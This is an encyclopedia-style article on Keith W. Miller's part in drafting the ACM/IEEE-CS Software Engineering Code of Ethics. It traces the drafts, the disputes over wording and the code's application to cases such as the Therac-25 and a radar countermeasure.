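# Keith W. Miller and the ACM/IEEE-CS Software Engineering Code of Ethics

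## How the code began and what Miller brought to it, 1993 to 1996

Keith W. Miller is an American computer scientist who works on software testing and computer ethics. The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (the Software Engineering Code) sets out the duties of people who build software. The two largest computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS), adopted it in late 1998 and published it in October 1999. Miller first led one of the volunteer groups that gathered material for the code, though he did not write the first draft. From early 1997 he sat with Don Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson on the executive committee that directed the code's revision.

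### Why the societies wanted a code

Both the ACM and the IEEE already had general codes of ethics in 1993. The new code grew out of a larger project to establish software engineering as a profession. According to *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson, 1997), the IEEE-CS Board of Governors set up a committee in May 1993 to plan how to do this, and the ACM Council endorsed a commission on software engineering the same year. By January 1994 the two societies had merged these efforts into a joint Steering Committee to set standards of practice that employers, certifying bodies and universities could rely on.

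The Steering Committee recommended that the societies adopt standard definitions, say what a software engineer needs to know, define ethical standards, and design curricula for undergraduate, graduate and continuing education. It gave the work to three task forces. One covered the body of knowledge and recommended practices, another covered the curriculum, and the third, on Software Engineering Ethics and Professional Practices (SEEPP), wrote the code.

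From the start, the code was meant both to protect people from bad software and to help software engineering win recognition as a profession. Gotterbarn and colleagues described codes as instruments "in the drive for professionalism and in establishing safeguards for society." The two aims are compatible, but they call for different documents. A group seeking recognition needs a code its members will broadly accept, while a code that protects the public may have to require things those members would rather not do.

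SEEPP's members were volunteers who split into working groups by topic and worked mostly by email. Miller led the group on Reliability and Safety.

The fullest account of what happened inside SEEPP is *Code Making* (2009), a history by the philosopher Michael Davis of the Illinois Institute of Technology. Davis and other members of the institute's Center for the Study of Ethics in the Professions followed the email discussion from the beginning as participant observers, and he later interviewed the main people involved. He is therefore unusually well informed, but he also has a stake in the story because he drafted the first version of the code. Miller read the whole manuscript, which makes plain errors about Miller's own part less likely, but he isn't an independent check because he had a stake too. The book seems most dependable on who sent what to whom and when, and less dependable on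 how much any one draft mattered.

### From software testing to ethics

Miller came to the subject from mathematics and testing. *About Keith Miller* lists a bachelor's degree in education from Concordia Teachers College (1973), a master's in mathematics from the College of William & Mary (1976) and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Iowa (1983). He is an emeritus professor of the University of Illinois Springfield and holds an endowed chair at the University of Missouri–St. Louis.

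In *Outstanding Service Award (2006)*, an interview for SIGCAS, the ACM's special interest group on computers and society, Miller said that his work on testing kept raising questions he could not answer with his reliability formulas. His main example was "How good is good enough?"

His own research shows the limits of the formulas. In 1992 Miller and six colleagues published "Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no errors" in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. The paper addresses a common problem. A tester picks *n* inputs at random from those the program will receive in use, runs them all, and sees no failure. The program may still contain faults, so the chance of failure on the next run is not zero, and the tester needs a way to estimate it.

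The paper takes a Bayesian approach, which combines the test results with an assumption about the program made beforehand. In the simplest case the tester starts with no opinion and treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the expected probability of failure on the next run is then

1 / (*n* + 2).

A thousand clean tests give an estimate of about one failure in a thousand runs. Lowering the estimate to one in a million takes about a million clean tests. Good evidence about the program from other sources can also lower the estimate, but no finite amount of testing can bring it to zero. The estimate holds only while the inputs in real use resemble those in the test.

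Whether to release the program depends on who could get hurt, how badly, and whether they had any say, and neither the formula nor more testing can settle those questions. One failure in a thousand runs is a nuisance in a word processor but a disaster in the software that flies an aircraft.

Miller looked for help in ethics. He told SIGCAS this was a natural step because his wife's doctorate was in bioethics and he came from a religious family. He then heard about a book by Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who wrote one of the first computer ethics textbooks. He contacted her and became, in his word, a "disciple". The University of Illinois Springfield profile *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010) tells the same story of a tester who found that mathematics alone was not enough. Both accounts come from Miller and look back over many years, so they are not really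 independent, but the publications fit the story.

By the early 1990s Miller belonged to a small circle of people who taught computer ethics. *Teaching Computer Ethics*, a volume from the National Conference on Computing and Values, has three background readings: one by the philosopher James Moor on what computer ethics is, one by Miller on fitting it into the computer science curriculum, and one by Gotterbarn on a final-year course. So Miller and Gotterbarn were writing for the same readers before they worked together on the code.

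The Steering Committee existed by January 1994, and that month Miller published a first answer to his question. "How good is good enough?", written with W. Robert Collins, Bethany Spielman and Phillip Wherry, appeared in the ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. One of its cases is the January 1990 failure that crippled AT&T's long-distance telephone network. The article uses a method from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that fair rules are the ones people would agree to if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. In the article, the possible places are the software's provider, its buyer, its user, and the "penumbra", which is everyone affected by the software who neither bought it nor uses it, such as the patients of a hospital that runs it.

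Someone who might turn out to be the patient would not agree to let the provider save a month of testing at the patient's risk. The article draws rules of thumb from this kind of reasoning. Providers should not increase harm to those who are worst off or add risk where the setting is already dangerous. When costs and benefits are hard to weigh, they should ask whether they could defend the decision in public.

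This improves on a failure rate alone because it considers the people who carry the risk. But nobody asks the patient or the user, so a provider who reasons carelessly, or in its own favour, can persuade itself that they would have agreed.

### The informed-consent paper of July 1996

In July 1996 Miller wrote a paper for the Reliability and Safety group that relied on actual consent instead. Its guiding principle was informed consent, the medical rule that a doctor must explain a treatment and its risks and get the patient's free agreement before going ahead. The paper covered what developers should disclose to clients, users and the public, and it proposed a document to record the consent.

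Two years later, Miller (1998) set out the reasoning for a wider audience in *Software informed consent*. He starts by asking whether developers should sell software "as is", with a total guarantee, or on some other terms. Developers can't offer a total guarantee, because technical difficulties make it impossible to deliver perfect software. But testing lets them predict statistically how reliable their software will be, so they have something worth telling the buyer. Similarly, a surgeon can't promise that an operation will succeed, but knows roughly how often it fails and owes the patient that knowledge. The article applies principles from medical ethics to computer professionals. Its Latin subtitle replaces *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", with *docete emptorem*, "teach the buyer".

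The proposal joins the two halves of Miller's work. Testing statistics provide the facts to disclose, and the people at risk decide whether the software is good enough for them, so the tester no longer has to decide alone.

It also has difficulties, and they are bigger in software than in medicine. A patient who signs a consent form is agreeing to their own operation, but the client who signs for a piece of software is often a company, the users are its employees, and the people a failure would injure may never have heard of the software. This is presumably why a scheme of this kind has to treat clients, users and the public separately. But telling the public about a risk is not the same as getting its consent, and it is hard to see how one could record the agreement of everyone who drives past a computer-controlled traffic light. For them, the imaginary bargain of the 1994 article may be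 the best option available.

Buyers may also not understand the risk they are accepting. A failure rate of one in ten thousand runs means little to a buyer who doesn't know how many runs happen in a day or what a failure looks like. And consent is worth less when every seller offers the same terms and the buyer needs the product.

SEEPP did not adopt the paper, probably in part because of its form. A code of ethics needs short statements of duty that cover a whole job, from cost estimates to the treatment of colleagues, but Miller had written a procedure for one kind of transaction.

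The draft code that the ACM printed in November 1997 with the article by Gotterbarn and colleagues contains little of the idea. The words "informed consent" occur once, in clause 3.05, which concerns engineers who take payment from more than one party for the same project. Some other clauses come closer to the idea. Clause 2.01 requires engineers to disclose dangers to the user, a third party or the environment, clause 6.08 to describe their software accurately, and clause 1.14 to make trade-offs clear to everyone concerned. No clause requires that people exposed to a program's faults first agree to the risk.

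The resemblance is not enough to credit even these neighbouring clauses to Miller. The IEEE's general code of 1990, one of the models the 1997 article lists, already told engineers to disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment, and to be honest in stating claims. Miller continued to argue for informed consent. His 1998 article cites the task force's draft code, which he had consulted online that May, so he was still making the case in a journal while he helped to revise a code that left most of the idea out.

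### Version 1: Mechler's list and Davis's rules

Another working group, Ed Mechler's, compiled the list of duties that became the code. During 1996 Davis turned the list into Version 1, which had seven rules with numbered clauses under them. Miller wrote neither the list nor the rules.

In Davis's arrangement, each rule states a general duty, and the clauses beneath it give particular things that the duty requires. The 1997 draft keeps this structure but calls the rules principles. It has eight principles and 80 clauses in all. Principle 1, for instance, requires software engineers to make sure, as far as possible, that their software is useful, of acceptable quality, on time, at reasonable cost and free of error. Its fifteen clauses include 1.07 on realistic estimates and 1.09 on adequate testing, debugging and review.

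The layout has practical advantages. An engineer in a dispute with a manager can point to a clause by number. A committee can add, drop or reword a clause without reopening the general duty above it, which matters when a couple of dozen volunteers are editing by email. The general duty still applies when no clause fits the case. The older codes gave the drafters less help with the layout. The IEEE's had ten short commitments and no clauses.

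A list of duties is a weaker way to specify how much of each is enough. Clause 1.09 requires "adequate" testing, and Principle 1 refers to "acceptable" quality. Miller's question arises over those words, and the code leaves it to the engineer's judgement. A consent procedure would at least have established who decides. But the code had to cover everything from games to reactor controls, and any fixed standard would have been too strict for some of that software or too lax for the rest.

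The early documents don't reliably show who did what. The 1997 article lists Gotterbarn as chair of the task force, Miller and Rogerson as its executive committee, and twenty other members. The list includes Mechler but omits Davis, even though the draft on the surrounding pages follows the plan Davis had drawn up the year before. The approved code later listed Davis as a member. The University of Illinois Springfield wrote in 2010 that Miller had played "a major role" in developing the code, but didn't specify the role. Up to the end of 1996, that description fits Mechler and Davis better than Miller.

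## From the first draft to the approved code, 1997 to 1999

Version 1 reached the Steering Committee in December 1996. In January 1997 Gotterbarn became sole chair of SEEPP and formed the executive committee with Miller and Rogerson. The three directed the revision until the two societies approved version 5.2 at the end of 1998.

### The executive committee

Gotterbarn taught at East Tennessee State University and Rogerson at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. They rewrote the text together in Leicester, and Miller sent comments from Illinois. Miller's seat on the committee gave him more say than an ordinary member of the task force, but he mostly commented on wording the other two had written.

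The published credits don't reflect this division of labour. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, the *Communications of the ACM* article that presented the final text, lists the three executive committee members first, with Gotterbarn as chair, and then twenty-two other members, including Davis and Mechler. The copyright line, dated 1998, names only the executive committee. A reader who had only the credits could easily suppose that the three wrote equal shares of the code. Miller's specific proposals are better evidence of his contribution, and one of them seems to have reached the final text almost intact.

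### From "avoid fads" to clause 3.06

Version 1 told software engineers to "avoid fads". This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because new methods and tools appear every year and an engineer choosing among them usually can't tell which will last. An old and respected method can also be wrong for a particular job.

In February 1997, while version 2 was out for comment, Miller proposed that engineers should follow the practices "most appropriate for the task at hand". Under this wording, engineers would judge a method, new or old, by how well it suits the job. They can at least gather evidence of that, for instance from similar projects or from a trial on part of the work.

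Clause 3.06 of the final code contains the same seven words. It requires engineers to follow the professional standards "most appropriate for the task at hand", when such standards are available, and to depart from them only for ethical or technical reasons. The phrase is probably Miller's, because the two texts are about 21 months apart and deal with the same subject, and he sat on the committee that directed every version in between. Other people may well have written the rest of the clause, since Miller's proposal was about practices, while the clause is about professional standards and limits when engineers may ignore them.

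*How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You* (Gotterbarn, 1999) reports considerable debate over clause 3.06. Some reviewers worried that nobody had specified, or could specify, which standard it meant. Others wanted to drop it because they thought that getting a product to market first justified abandoning standards. The clause survived, and it does not accept commercial advantage as a reason to depart from standards. But Miller's phrase still lets a manager in a hurry argue that a quicker, laxer standard is the most appropriate one for the task.

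### Versions 2 to 5.2

Gotterbarn gives this chronology, except that he puts a month on each society's approval.

| Version | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1996 | SEEPP delivered it to the Steering Committee |
| 2 | January to March 1997 | SEEPP circulated it for comment; the bulletins of two ACM special interest groups printed it in July |
| 3 | November 1997 | *Computer*, the IEEE-CS magazine, and *Communications of the ACM* printed it with a ballot |
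| 4 | December 1997 | The Steering Committee received a revision based on the ballots and comments |
| 5 | September 1998 | It passed a full IEEE technical review |
| 5.2 | Late 1998 | It passed legal review, and both societies approved it |

Version 3 probably had the most readers, since it appeared in magazines that went to the members of both societies. But those readers had little time to influence version 4. The revision went to the Steering Committee in December, so the executive committee had at most two months to collect the ballots, read the comments and rewrite the text. The technical review came nine months later, which left more time to reconsider the text.

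SEEPP also sought comments from outside the two societies. Major companies posted early drafts on their bulletin boards for employees, and Gotterbarn reports participants from every continent. He thinks it "not unreasonable" to see the code as a movement toward an international consensus among software engineers. He is right to be cautious, because the respondents chose to take part, and engineers who saw no need for a code of ethics had less reason to read 80 clauses and send in a ballot. The comments are better evidence of what interested engineers would accept than of what the whole occupation believed.

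### What the revision changed

By version 3, Davis's seven rules had become eight principles. The new name suits a document that leaves a lot to judgement, since people tend to think of rules as either kept or broken. The additional principle covers managers. Its requirements in the approved code include not asking an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code and not punishing anyone for raising ethical concerns.

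The largest change after version 3 was to the order of the principles. Version 3 put the principle on the product first and the one on the public second, but the approved code starts with the public. According to *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, professionals should consider their obligations in the new order. The preamble also makes the public's health, safety and welfare the primary concern in every judgement.

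The approved code put the public interest first, which gave engineers a way to settle conflicts between duties. Gotterbarn criticised other codes for giving rules equal priority, which leaves readers with no guidance when two rules conflict. If an employer wants to keep quiet about a fault that could injure people, for example, the approved code puts safety ahead of loyalty to the employer. Several provisions include the same priority. Engineers must serve the best interests of clients and employers "consistent with the public interest", and the same condition applies to keeping information confidential. Clause 6.06 even allows engineers to break a law in exceptional circumstances if obeying it would be inconsistent with the public interest.

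The new order favours protecting the public over seeking professional recognition. It probably also helped with recognition, because a group that asks for public trust is more likely to get it if it doesn't appear to put its own products first.

The committee also rewrote the preamble and gave engineers five things to think about when the clauses don't settle a case:

- who their work affects, considered broadly
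- whether they and their colleagues are treating people with due respect
- what a reasonably well-informed public would think of the decision
- what the decision will do to the people with the least power
- whether an ideal professional would act this way

The items about the public and about the least powerful resemble the rules of thumb in Miller's 1994 article with Collins, Spielman and Wherry. Miller may have suggested these items, or the article may have influenced Gotterbarn and Rogerson. But both ideas were common in ethics well before 1994, and Gotterbarn and Rogerson did the rewriting, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of Miller's influence than the seven words in clause 3.06.

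Some changes filled gaps. Clause 3.15 requires engineers to treat maintenance (the repair and improvement of existing software) as professionally as new development. The article on the approval explains that new development usually gets a broad review within a company, while maintenance is often checked only by the people nearby. Maintenance therefore depends more on the individual engineer. Clause 8.07 forbids unfair treatment based on irrelevant prejudices, and the committee left it open-ended to cover new social concerns as they arose.

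For all the rearranging, the code didn't grow. The approved text has as many principles and clauses as version 3.

### Three disputes

Gotterbarn describes three controversies: how to approach ethics, how much the code could demand of engineers with little power, and whether it should name technical standards. He lists technical standards last in what he calls an order of rising significance, which would make it the most serious, but later writes that the major tension was over approaches to ethics. The later statement fits the result better, because the disagreement over ethics affected the form of the whole document.

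Two camps disagreed about how detailed the code should be. One wanted a short, inspiring code that left professionals free to use their own judgement. Gotterbarn associates this camp with virtue ethics, because its members believed that people of good character need only a push in the right direction. The other camp wanted the code to spell out rights and obligations precisely. One of its reviewers asked for a measurement for every duty, including the exact number of tests that would count as adequate. According to Gotterbarn, any duty that satisfied one camp was unacceptable to the other.

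The committee compromised by publishing the code in two lengths. The short version states each of the eight principles in a sentence, which suited the camp that wanted an inspirational code. The full version adds the clauses that set out engineers' obligations. According to the article on the approval, the short version should not be treated as a code in its own right, because engineers need the details to apply the principles.

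Gotterbarn argued for keeping the detail. He distinguishes the obligations that everyone has, such as fairness, from the greater care that any professional owes to the people affected by their work, and from obligations specific to one profession. A code with only general values would not cover testing or specifications, and software engineers would hardly need their own. This is a good reason to have clauses, but it doesn't show how precise they should be. The reviewer who wanted an exact number of tests didn't get one, and clause 3.10 still requires only "adequate" testing.

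Some reviewers liked certain duties in principle but said they lacked the authority to carry them out. Their example was clause 3.05, which requires engineers to ensure an appropriate method for any project they work on. They said only a project manager could ensure this.

They had a point, because a junior programmer can recommend a method and object to a bad one but can't ensure that the team uses a good one. The approved clause still contains the word "ensure". The programmer gets some relief from the words "as appropriate" at the head of the list and from the management principle, which puts duties on the people with authority. But an engineer whose manager ignores the code still has a duty without the means to fulfil it.

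Several people asked the task force to write particular techniques into the code of ethics. One proposal would have required path testing for all software with a cyclomatic complexity above 12. Path testing means running a program along its independent routes and checking the results, and cyclomatic complexity measures the number of those routes. For a simple routine, it is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, so a routine with twelve decisions has a complexity of 13 and would have come under the rule.

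A rule like this is easier to check than one that requires "adequate testing". The task force rejected it because techniques improve quickly and a revision of the code takes at least a year, so a named technique could be obsolete by the time the societies approved it. Naming some standards and not others could also have endorsed the chosen ones too early and slowed the development of better ones. Where good practices compete, the task force wanted engineers to choose between them.

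These reasons seem sound for a code that covers all software, but they don't rule out a separate technical appendix that the societies could have updated more often. The decision also made Miller's phrase more important, because the code names no techniques and an engineer who follows clause 3.06 has to work out which standards suit the task.

### Stronger and weaker wording

Many reviewers wanted to tighten the code, and Gotterbarn gives examples. One clause required engineers to disclose any dangers that the software created. Reviewers added "actual or potential" so that nobody could justify keeping quiet about a danger by saying it had not yet become real. In another clause, "be fair and truthful" became "be fair and avoid deception", because someone can mislead people by leaving things out without saying anything false.

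The remaining example is clause 6.08, on taking responsibility for detecting, correcting and reporting errors. Gotterbarn writes that it originally covered "significant errors" and that most reviewers wanted the adjective removed. Otherwise an engineer could admit to finding many errors and claim that none was significant. The approved clause says only "errors".

It is less clear which version contained the longer phrase. Version 1 has "significant" before "error", but in its first rule. Version 3 doesn't contain the phrase, and its clause 6.08 is about describing software accurately. Gotterbarn may be quoting version 4 or 5, or he may have attached version 1's wording to the final clause number. He is not always exact elsewhere. For example, he writes that the code refers to "currently accepted standards", but those words are not in the approved text. His account of why reviewers wanted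 a change is probably more reliable than his quotations from the drafts.

Reviewers also closed this loophole in only one place. "Significant" still limits a duty in five clauses of the approved code, which cover reporting issues of social concern (2.07), explaining trade-offs (3.01), documenting problems (3.11), and raising or reporting violations of the code (6.12 and 6.13). Some limit makes sense, since few people would want engineers to report every trivial breach. But an engineer who wants to avoid a confrontation can use the word as the reviewers feared.

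Davis objected that other changes had weakened the code. He had drafted version 1, so he had a reason to prefer the earlier wording, but comparing version 3 with the approved text partly supports his objection. The product principle in version 3 required engineers to ensure, as far as possible, that their software was free of error. The approved principle requires "the highest professional standards possible" and doesn't mention freedom from error. The approved wording is looser but also more realistic, as Miller's own work on testing had shown.

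The change to the clause on trade-offs is harder to classify. Version 3 required engineers to make trade-offs clear to everyone concerned. Under clause 3.01 of the approved code, the employer and the client must understand and accept significant trade-offs, while users and the public need only have them "available for consideration". This strengthened the duty to employers and clients but arguably weakened the duty to users and the public, since engineers can make information available without making it clear.

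Clause 3.01 is also the closest the approved code comes to the informed consent that Miller had proposed in 1996, but it requires agreement only from the employer and the client. Version 3 used the phrase "informed consent" once, but the phrase does not appear in the approved text.

The committee's general reason for avoiding stricter language was concern that people would read the code legalistically. Gotterbarn explains that the code acknowledges that its statements are incomplete and should not be read as law. The preamble describes the clauses as illustrations and warns against using parts of the code in isolation to justify errors. This protects engineers from hostile readers who seize on a single clause, but it also makes it harder to hold an engineer to any one clause.

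### When the societies approved the code

The sources give slightly different dates for the code's approval. Davis (2007), in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics*, writes that the ACM's Executive Council approved it on 19 October 1998 and that the IEEE-CS board followed "a few months later". Gotterbarn dates the ACM's approval to November and the IEEE-CS's to December.

Gotterbarn chaired the task force and wrote within about a year of the events, but he gives only the months. Davis wrote much later, but he names a day and a body, which suggests he worked from a record. Both could be right if, for example, the ACM's council voted in October and the society completed or announced the approval in November. 19 October seems the better date for the ACM vote, though with some doubt, and December is the best available date for the IEEE-CS. Either way, both societies had probably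 adopted the code by the end of 1998, and *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* describes the decision as unanimous among the leaders of both.

The code appeared in print in October 1999, so people often date it to that year. In a January 2016 press release, the IEEE-CS described the code as recently approved, but this is not evidence of a second approval.

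## What the code asks of software engineers, and whether it works

The approved code covers "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", so it applies to students, teachers and managers as well as programmers. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* opens with the short version, followed by the preamble and the eight principles with their 80 clauses.

### The eight principles

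| Principle | General duty | Clauses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Act consistently with the public interest | 8 | 1.03: approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe |
| 2. Client and employer | Serve their best interests, consistent with the public interest | 9 | 2.06: tell them promptly if a project is likely to fail |
| 3. Product | Meet the highest professional standards possible | 15 | 3.09: give realistic estimates of cost, schedule and quality, with their uncertainty |
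| 4. Judgment | Keep one's professional judgement honest and independent | 6 | 4.05: disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest |
| 5. Management | Manage software work ethically | 12 | 5.10: give people accused of violating the code a fair hearing |
| 6. Profession | Advance the profession's integrity and reputation, consistent with the public interest | 13 | 6.10: avoid businesses that are in conflict with the code |
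| 7. Colleagues | Treat colleagues fairly and support them | 8 | 7.05: give a fair hearing to a colleague's concerns |
| 8. Self | Keep learning and promote ethical practice | 9 | 8.04: understand the environment in which people will use the software |

The code pays little attention to engineers' own interests. The principle called Self is mostly about the duty to keep learning, and clauses 1.02 and 6.05 mention engineers' interests only to limit them. Most of the protection the code gives engineers comes from the duties of their managers, who must pay them fairly (5.07) and not punish them for raising ethical concerns (5.12).

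### What an engineer is responsible for

A software engineer has all three kinds of obligation that Gotterbarn distinguishes: those of any person, those of any professional, and those specific to the job. A tester who reports results honestly but runs too few tests has behaved decently as a person but fallen short as a software engineer.

Clause 1.01 requires engineers to "accept full responsibility for their own work". Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, distinguish several meanings of responsibility. Their example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed three patients and seriously injured three others between 1985 and 1987. The operators caused the overdoses in the sense that they started the treatments, but they followed standard procedures and the display misled them. The developers and system engineers were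 responsible for the design because it was their job, and the manufacturer could have been liable in court. Loui and Miller argue that moral responsibility tends to be shared, and that sharing it doesn't reduce it to the point where nobody is responsible.

On this view, an engineer who notices a dangerous flaw must point it out, even if checking that part was someone else's job. Clause 1.01 doesn't require this because it covers only the engineer's own work. Clause 1.04 goes further by requiring engineers to disclose dangers associated with software, whoever wrote it. But it applies only to dangers they "reasonably believe" to exist, so it may not require anything of an engineer who never looks for them.

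Clause 1.03 is more demanding on this point, since a belief in a program's safety is well founded only if someone has looked for problems. Gotterbarn and Miller (2004), in *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum*, apply it to a fictional quality control manager, George Babbage, who tests the control software of an experimental jet fighter. Simulations show that the plane can become unstable and crash. After the developers patch the software, it passes every simulation, but Babbage suspects a deeper design flaw. His superiors refuse a redesign because of the delay and hint that he will lose his job if he doesn't sign off.

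Gotterbarn and Miller conclude that Babbage must not sign until he is reasonably sure the software is safe. They also accept that his managers could be right, since he seems to have given them little evidence. They suggest a short delay for more testing, which could confirm his suspicion or remove it. They read the code as putting the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the software, so Babbage doesn't have to prove that the plane will crash. This doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and for that they rely on professional judgement and cite Miller's 1994 article.

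They also point out that the test pilot knows the risks, while people living under the flight path probably haven't agreed to take part. In their second case, a consultant named Leikessa Jones offers a toy company three or more levels of security for its personnel database. The company picks the cheapest, which she considers inadequate for medical records and salaries. Gotterbarn and Miller think she should never have offered it, even though leaving it out would have given the client fewer options. The employees bear most of the risk, so the client's informed agreement doesn't make the system acceptable. This limits Miller's idea of informed consent, at least where the person who signs isn't the person at risk.

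*Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* calls the obligation to the public "the final arbiter in all decisions" when duties conflict. This limits Jones's duty under clause 2.05 to keep her client's information confidential. Gotterbarn and Miller hold that if the security is bad enough, her duty to the employees comes first.

### A case from start to finish

The code ranks duties, but according to its preamble it is not "a simple ethical algorithm". The drafters expected some standards to conflict with each other or with standards from other sources. Engineers also have to decide what the public interest is in a given case before giving it priority, and the preamble's five questions are meant to help them do this.

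Gotterbarn and Miller (2009), in *The Public Is the Priority*, work through a fictional case set in 2011. A company's most profitable product is radar software that lets soldiers and police locate people through walls, to within 10 centimetres, from up to 100 metres away. The company now wants software that defeats the radar by shifting the target's apparent position several metres without alerting the user. It could then sell the radar to one side and the countermeasure to that side's adversaries. It asks the lead programmer of the original system to build the new one and, citing national security, forbids any discussion of the project.

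Principle 2 requires the programmer to serve the employer, and clause 2.05 to keep the employer's secrets. But clause 1.04 requires the programmer to disclose the danger that someone aiming by the false reading may shoot a person in the next room. Gotterbarn and Miller resolve this conflict in favour of the public.

The preamble's questions point the same way, though less firmly than one might expect:

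- The work affects the people the radar targets, anyone near them, and the soldiers or police who trust the reading.
- The company deceives its radar customers, so it is hard to argue that it treats them with respect.
- A well-informed public would probably object to a company that secretly arms both sides.
- The least powerful are the people behind the wall, who may include both the intended target and a bystander. The countermeasure could save the target and kill the bystander.
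- An ideal professional would at least refuse to build it without an answer to these points.

The programmer should first raise the problem inside the company. Under clause 2.07, engineers should identify and document significant issues of social concern and report them to the employer. Under clause 6.12, they should raise significant violations of the code with the people involved, unless that is impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. Gotterbarn and Miller suggest talking to managers, getting a second opinion from an ethics adviser or a lawyer, and then going to the executives. Clause 5.11 forbids managers to ask for work that is inconsistent with the code.

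If the company persists, the programmer has to go outside it. Clause 6.13 requires engineers to report significant violations to "appropriate authorities" when it is clear that consulting those involved is impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. Read literally, the clause doesn't cover consultation that was tried and failed. Gotterbarn and Miller apply it to that situation too. The drafters surely intended this, because otherwise a company could avoid an outside report by listening to the engineer and changing nothing.

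Gotterbarn and Miller call the decision "straightforward", though not easy to carry out. The order of the steps is straightforward, but the programmer may not be sure of having reached the last one. Armies routinely use decoys and jamming against each other's sensors, and the code doesn't forbid military work. The strongest objections are to the secret sale to both sides and the risk to bystanders, though a manager might dispute the size of that risk. The secrecy is also a legal problem. Clause 6.06 allows engineers to break a law in exceptional circumstances, but disclosing a national security secret could mean prison. The programmer would do best to take legal advice and look for an official who may lawfully hear the complaint before considering the press.

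Gotterbarn and Miller admit that the personal consequences of whistle-blowing "might be catastrophic" and that the record of support for engineers who do it is not very encouraging. The code gives the programmer good reasons to speak up, but it does not protect the programmer from a company that ignores the code.

### When nobody notices a danger

The programmer in the radar case knows what the software is for. The two real cases in the 2009 article are harder because the engineers may not have seen any ethical question.

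In October 2008 a Qantas jet went into a steep dive that injured 51 people. A faulty unit had produced wrong values for the plane's angle of attack (the angle at which its wings meet the air), and the flight control computers responded by pushing the nose down. The autopilot had already disconnected, but the computers could still override the pilots to protect the plane from a stall. Gotterbarn and Miller argue that the software should have taken more account of the quality of its inputs before acting on them. They say the problem was not purely technical, because deciding when a computer may override a pilot put the passengers' lives at stake.

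The other case concerns a program that planned radiation treatment at a cancer hospital in Panama City. Technicians changed the way they used it in August 2000, and 28 patients had received overdoses by late March 2001. Gotterbarn and Miller write that the change contributed to 17 deaths. The program accepted data in several ways but checked it for safety in only some of them, and the resulting treatment plans looked identical. The manufacturer had disclaimed all responsibility for the accuracy of the calculations and told users to check them. Gotterbarn and Miller argue that a disclaimer does not remove the manufacturer's responsibility to the people the software affects. They add that the developers should have known about the Therac-25 and taken extraordinary care with data entry and dose limits.

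That seems right about Panama, where an earlier disaster had pointed to the same kind of fault. It is less convincing evidence that the code would have prevented either accident. A developer who believed the software was safe could have read clause 1.03 and signed off in good conscience. The code helps such a developer only if it prompts them to look again at how people will actually use the program, and clause 8.04 is one of the few that directly encourage this.

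### Adoption and teaching

By late 1999 the code's adopters included Construx Software in Washington state, a Siemens software centre in Bangalore, Pointer Software Systems in Israel, and the Royal Mail and the Institute for the Management of Information Systems in the United Kingdom. Monmouth University used the code in training for a US Army software centre. Gotterbarn reports that some employment contracts included it. By 2004 it was available in seven more languages, including Croatian and Japanese. Computing societies worldwide have adopted it, according to a summary of Davis's history on the Internet Archive.

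Gotterbarn (1999), in *Not All Codes Are Created Equal*, called the code "a success story" in the month it appeared in print. That was a fair description of its approval and early adoption, but it was too soon to know whether the code had changed anyone's conduct. Adoption can mean anything from a contract term to a link on a website, and most reports of it come from the code's drafters.

Gotterbarn and Miller taught the code by having students apply it to cases in small groups, in written homework and in debates where students took turns defending a decision. Some students found the code daunting to study by itself, but most became more enthusiastic when they used it to solve a realistic problem. This is the teachers' own impression, and they did not measure whether the students later behaved differently. Other teachers also use the code. The University of Hawaii's *What are the professional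 codes of software engineering ethics?*, a page for a software engineering course, introduces it alongside the ACM's general code and warns students not to treat either as a checklist.

### A code without sanctions

Doctors can lose the right to practise for breaking the rules of medicine, but software engineers mostly can't, because they don't need a licence or membership of a professional society to work. Gotterbarn conceded in 1999 that "there are no realistic sanctions that can be imposed for code violations". He expected sanctions only if the code became a generally accepted standard and both society and legislators came to see a breach as negligence, malpractice or poor workmanship.

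He defended the code by arguing that its drafters had built it for other purposes. In his view, a code for an emerging profession should educate, guide, support and inspire its members, and engineers can use it as "counterpressure" against people who push them to act badly. He also predicted that customers would eventually refuse to deal with companies that didn't follow the code.

The defence works best where an employer has adopted the code. An engineer there can cite clause 5.11 and ask the company to keep its own commitment, and clause 5.10 calls for due process for anyone accused of violating the code. Elsewhere, the defence depends on whether the manager cares what the ACM and IEEE-CS think. There was also a practical obstacle to the prediction about customers, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows the code or only displays it.

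Professional licensing could have given the code more force, but it made little progress in the following years. In 2007 Loui and Miller wrote that Texas was the only American state to license software engineers and that the ACM still opposed state licensing. The ACM's general code is somewhat more binding because ACM members agree to abide by it, as noted in a Communications of the ACM article on a draft of the 2018 version. But developers can avoid that obligation by not joining the ACM.

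### Does reading a code change decisions?

A code without sanctions can work only if it influences what people decide. The best-known test of this in software development used the ACM's general code. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

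About half of the participants (29 students and 49 professionals) learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version with a link to the full text. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short cases and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. The researchers took seven cases from questions on a website for programmers and four from an earlier study of business students.

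They found no statistically significant difference on any of the cases, for students or professionals. In one case, a developer could either copy company code to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Staying late was chosen by 41 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics and 47 of the 56 who didn't, which is 84% in both groups.

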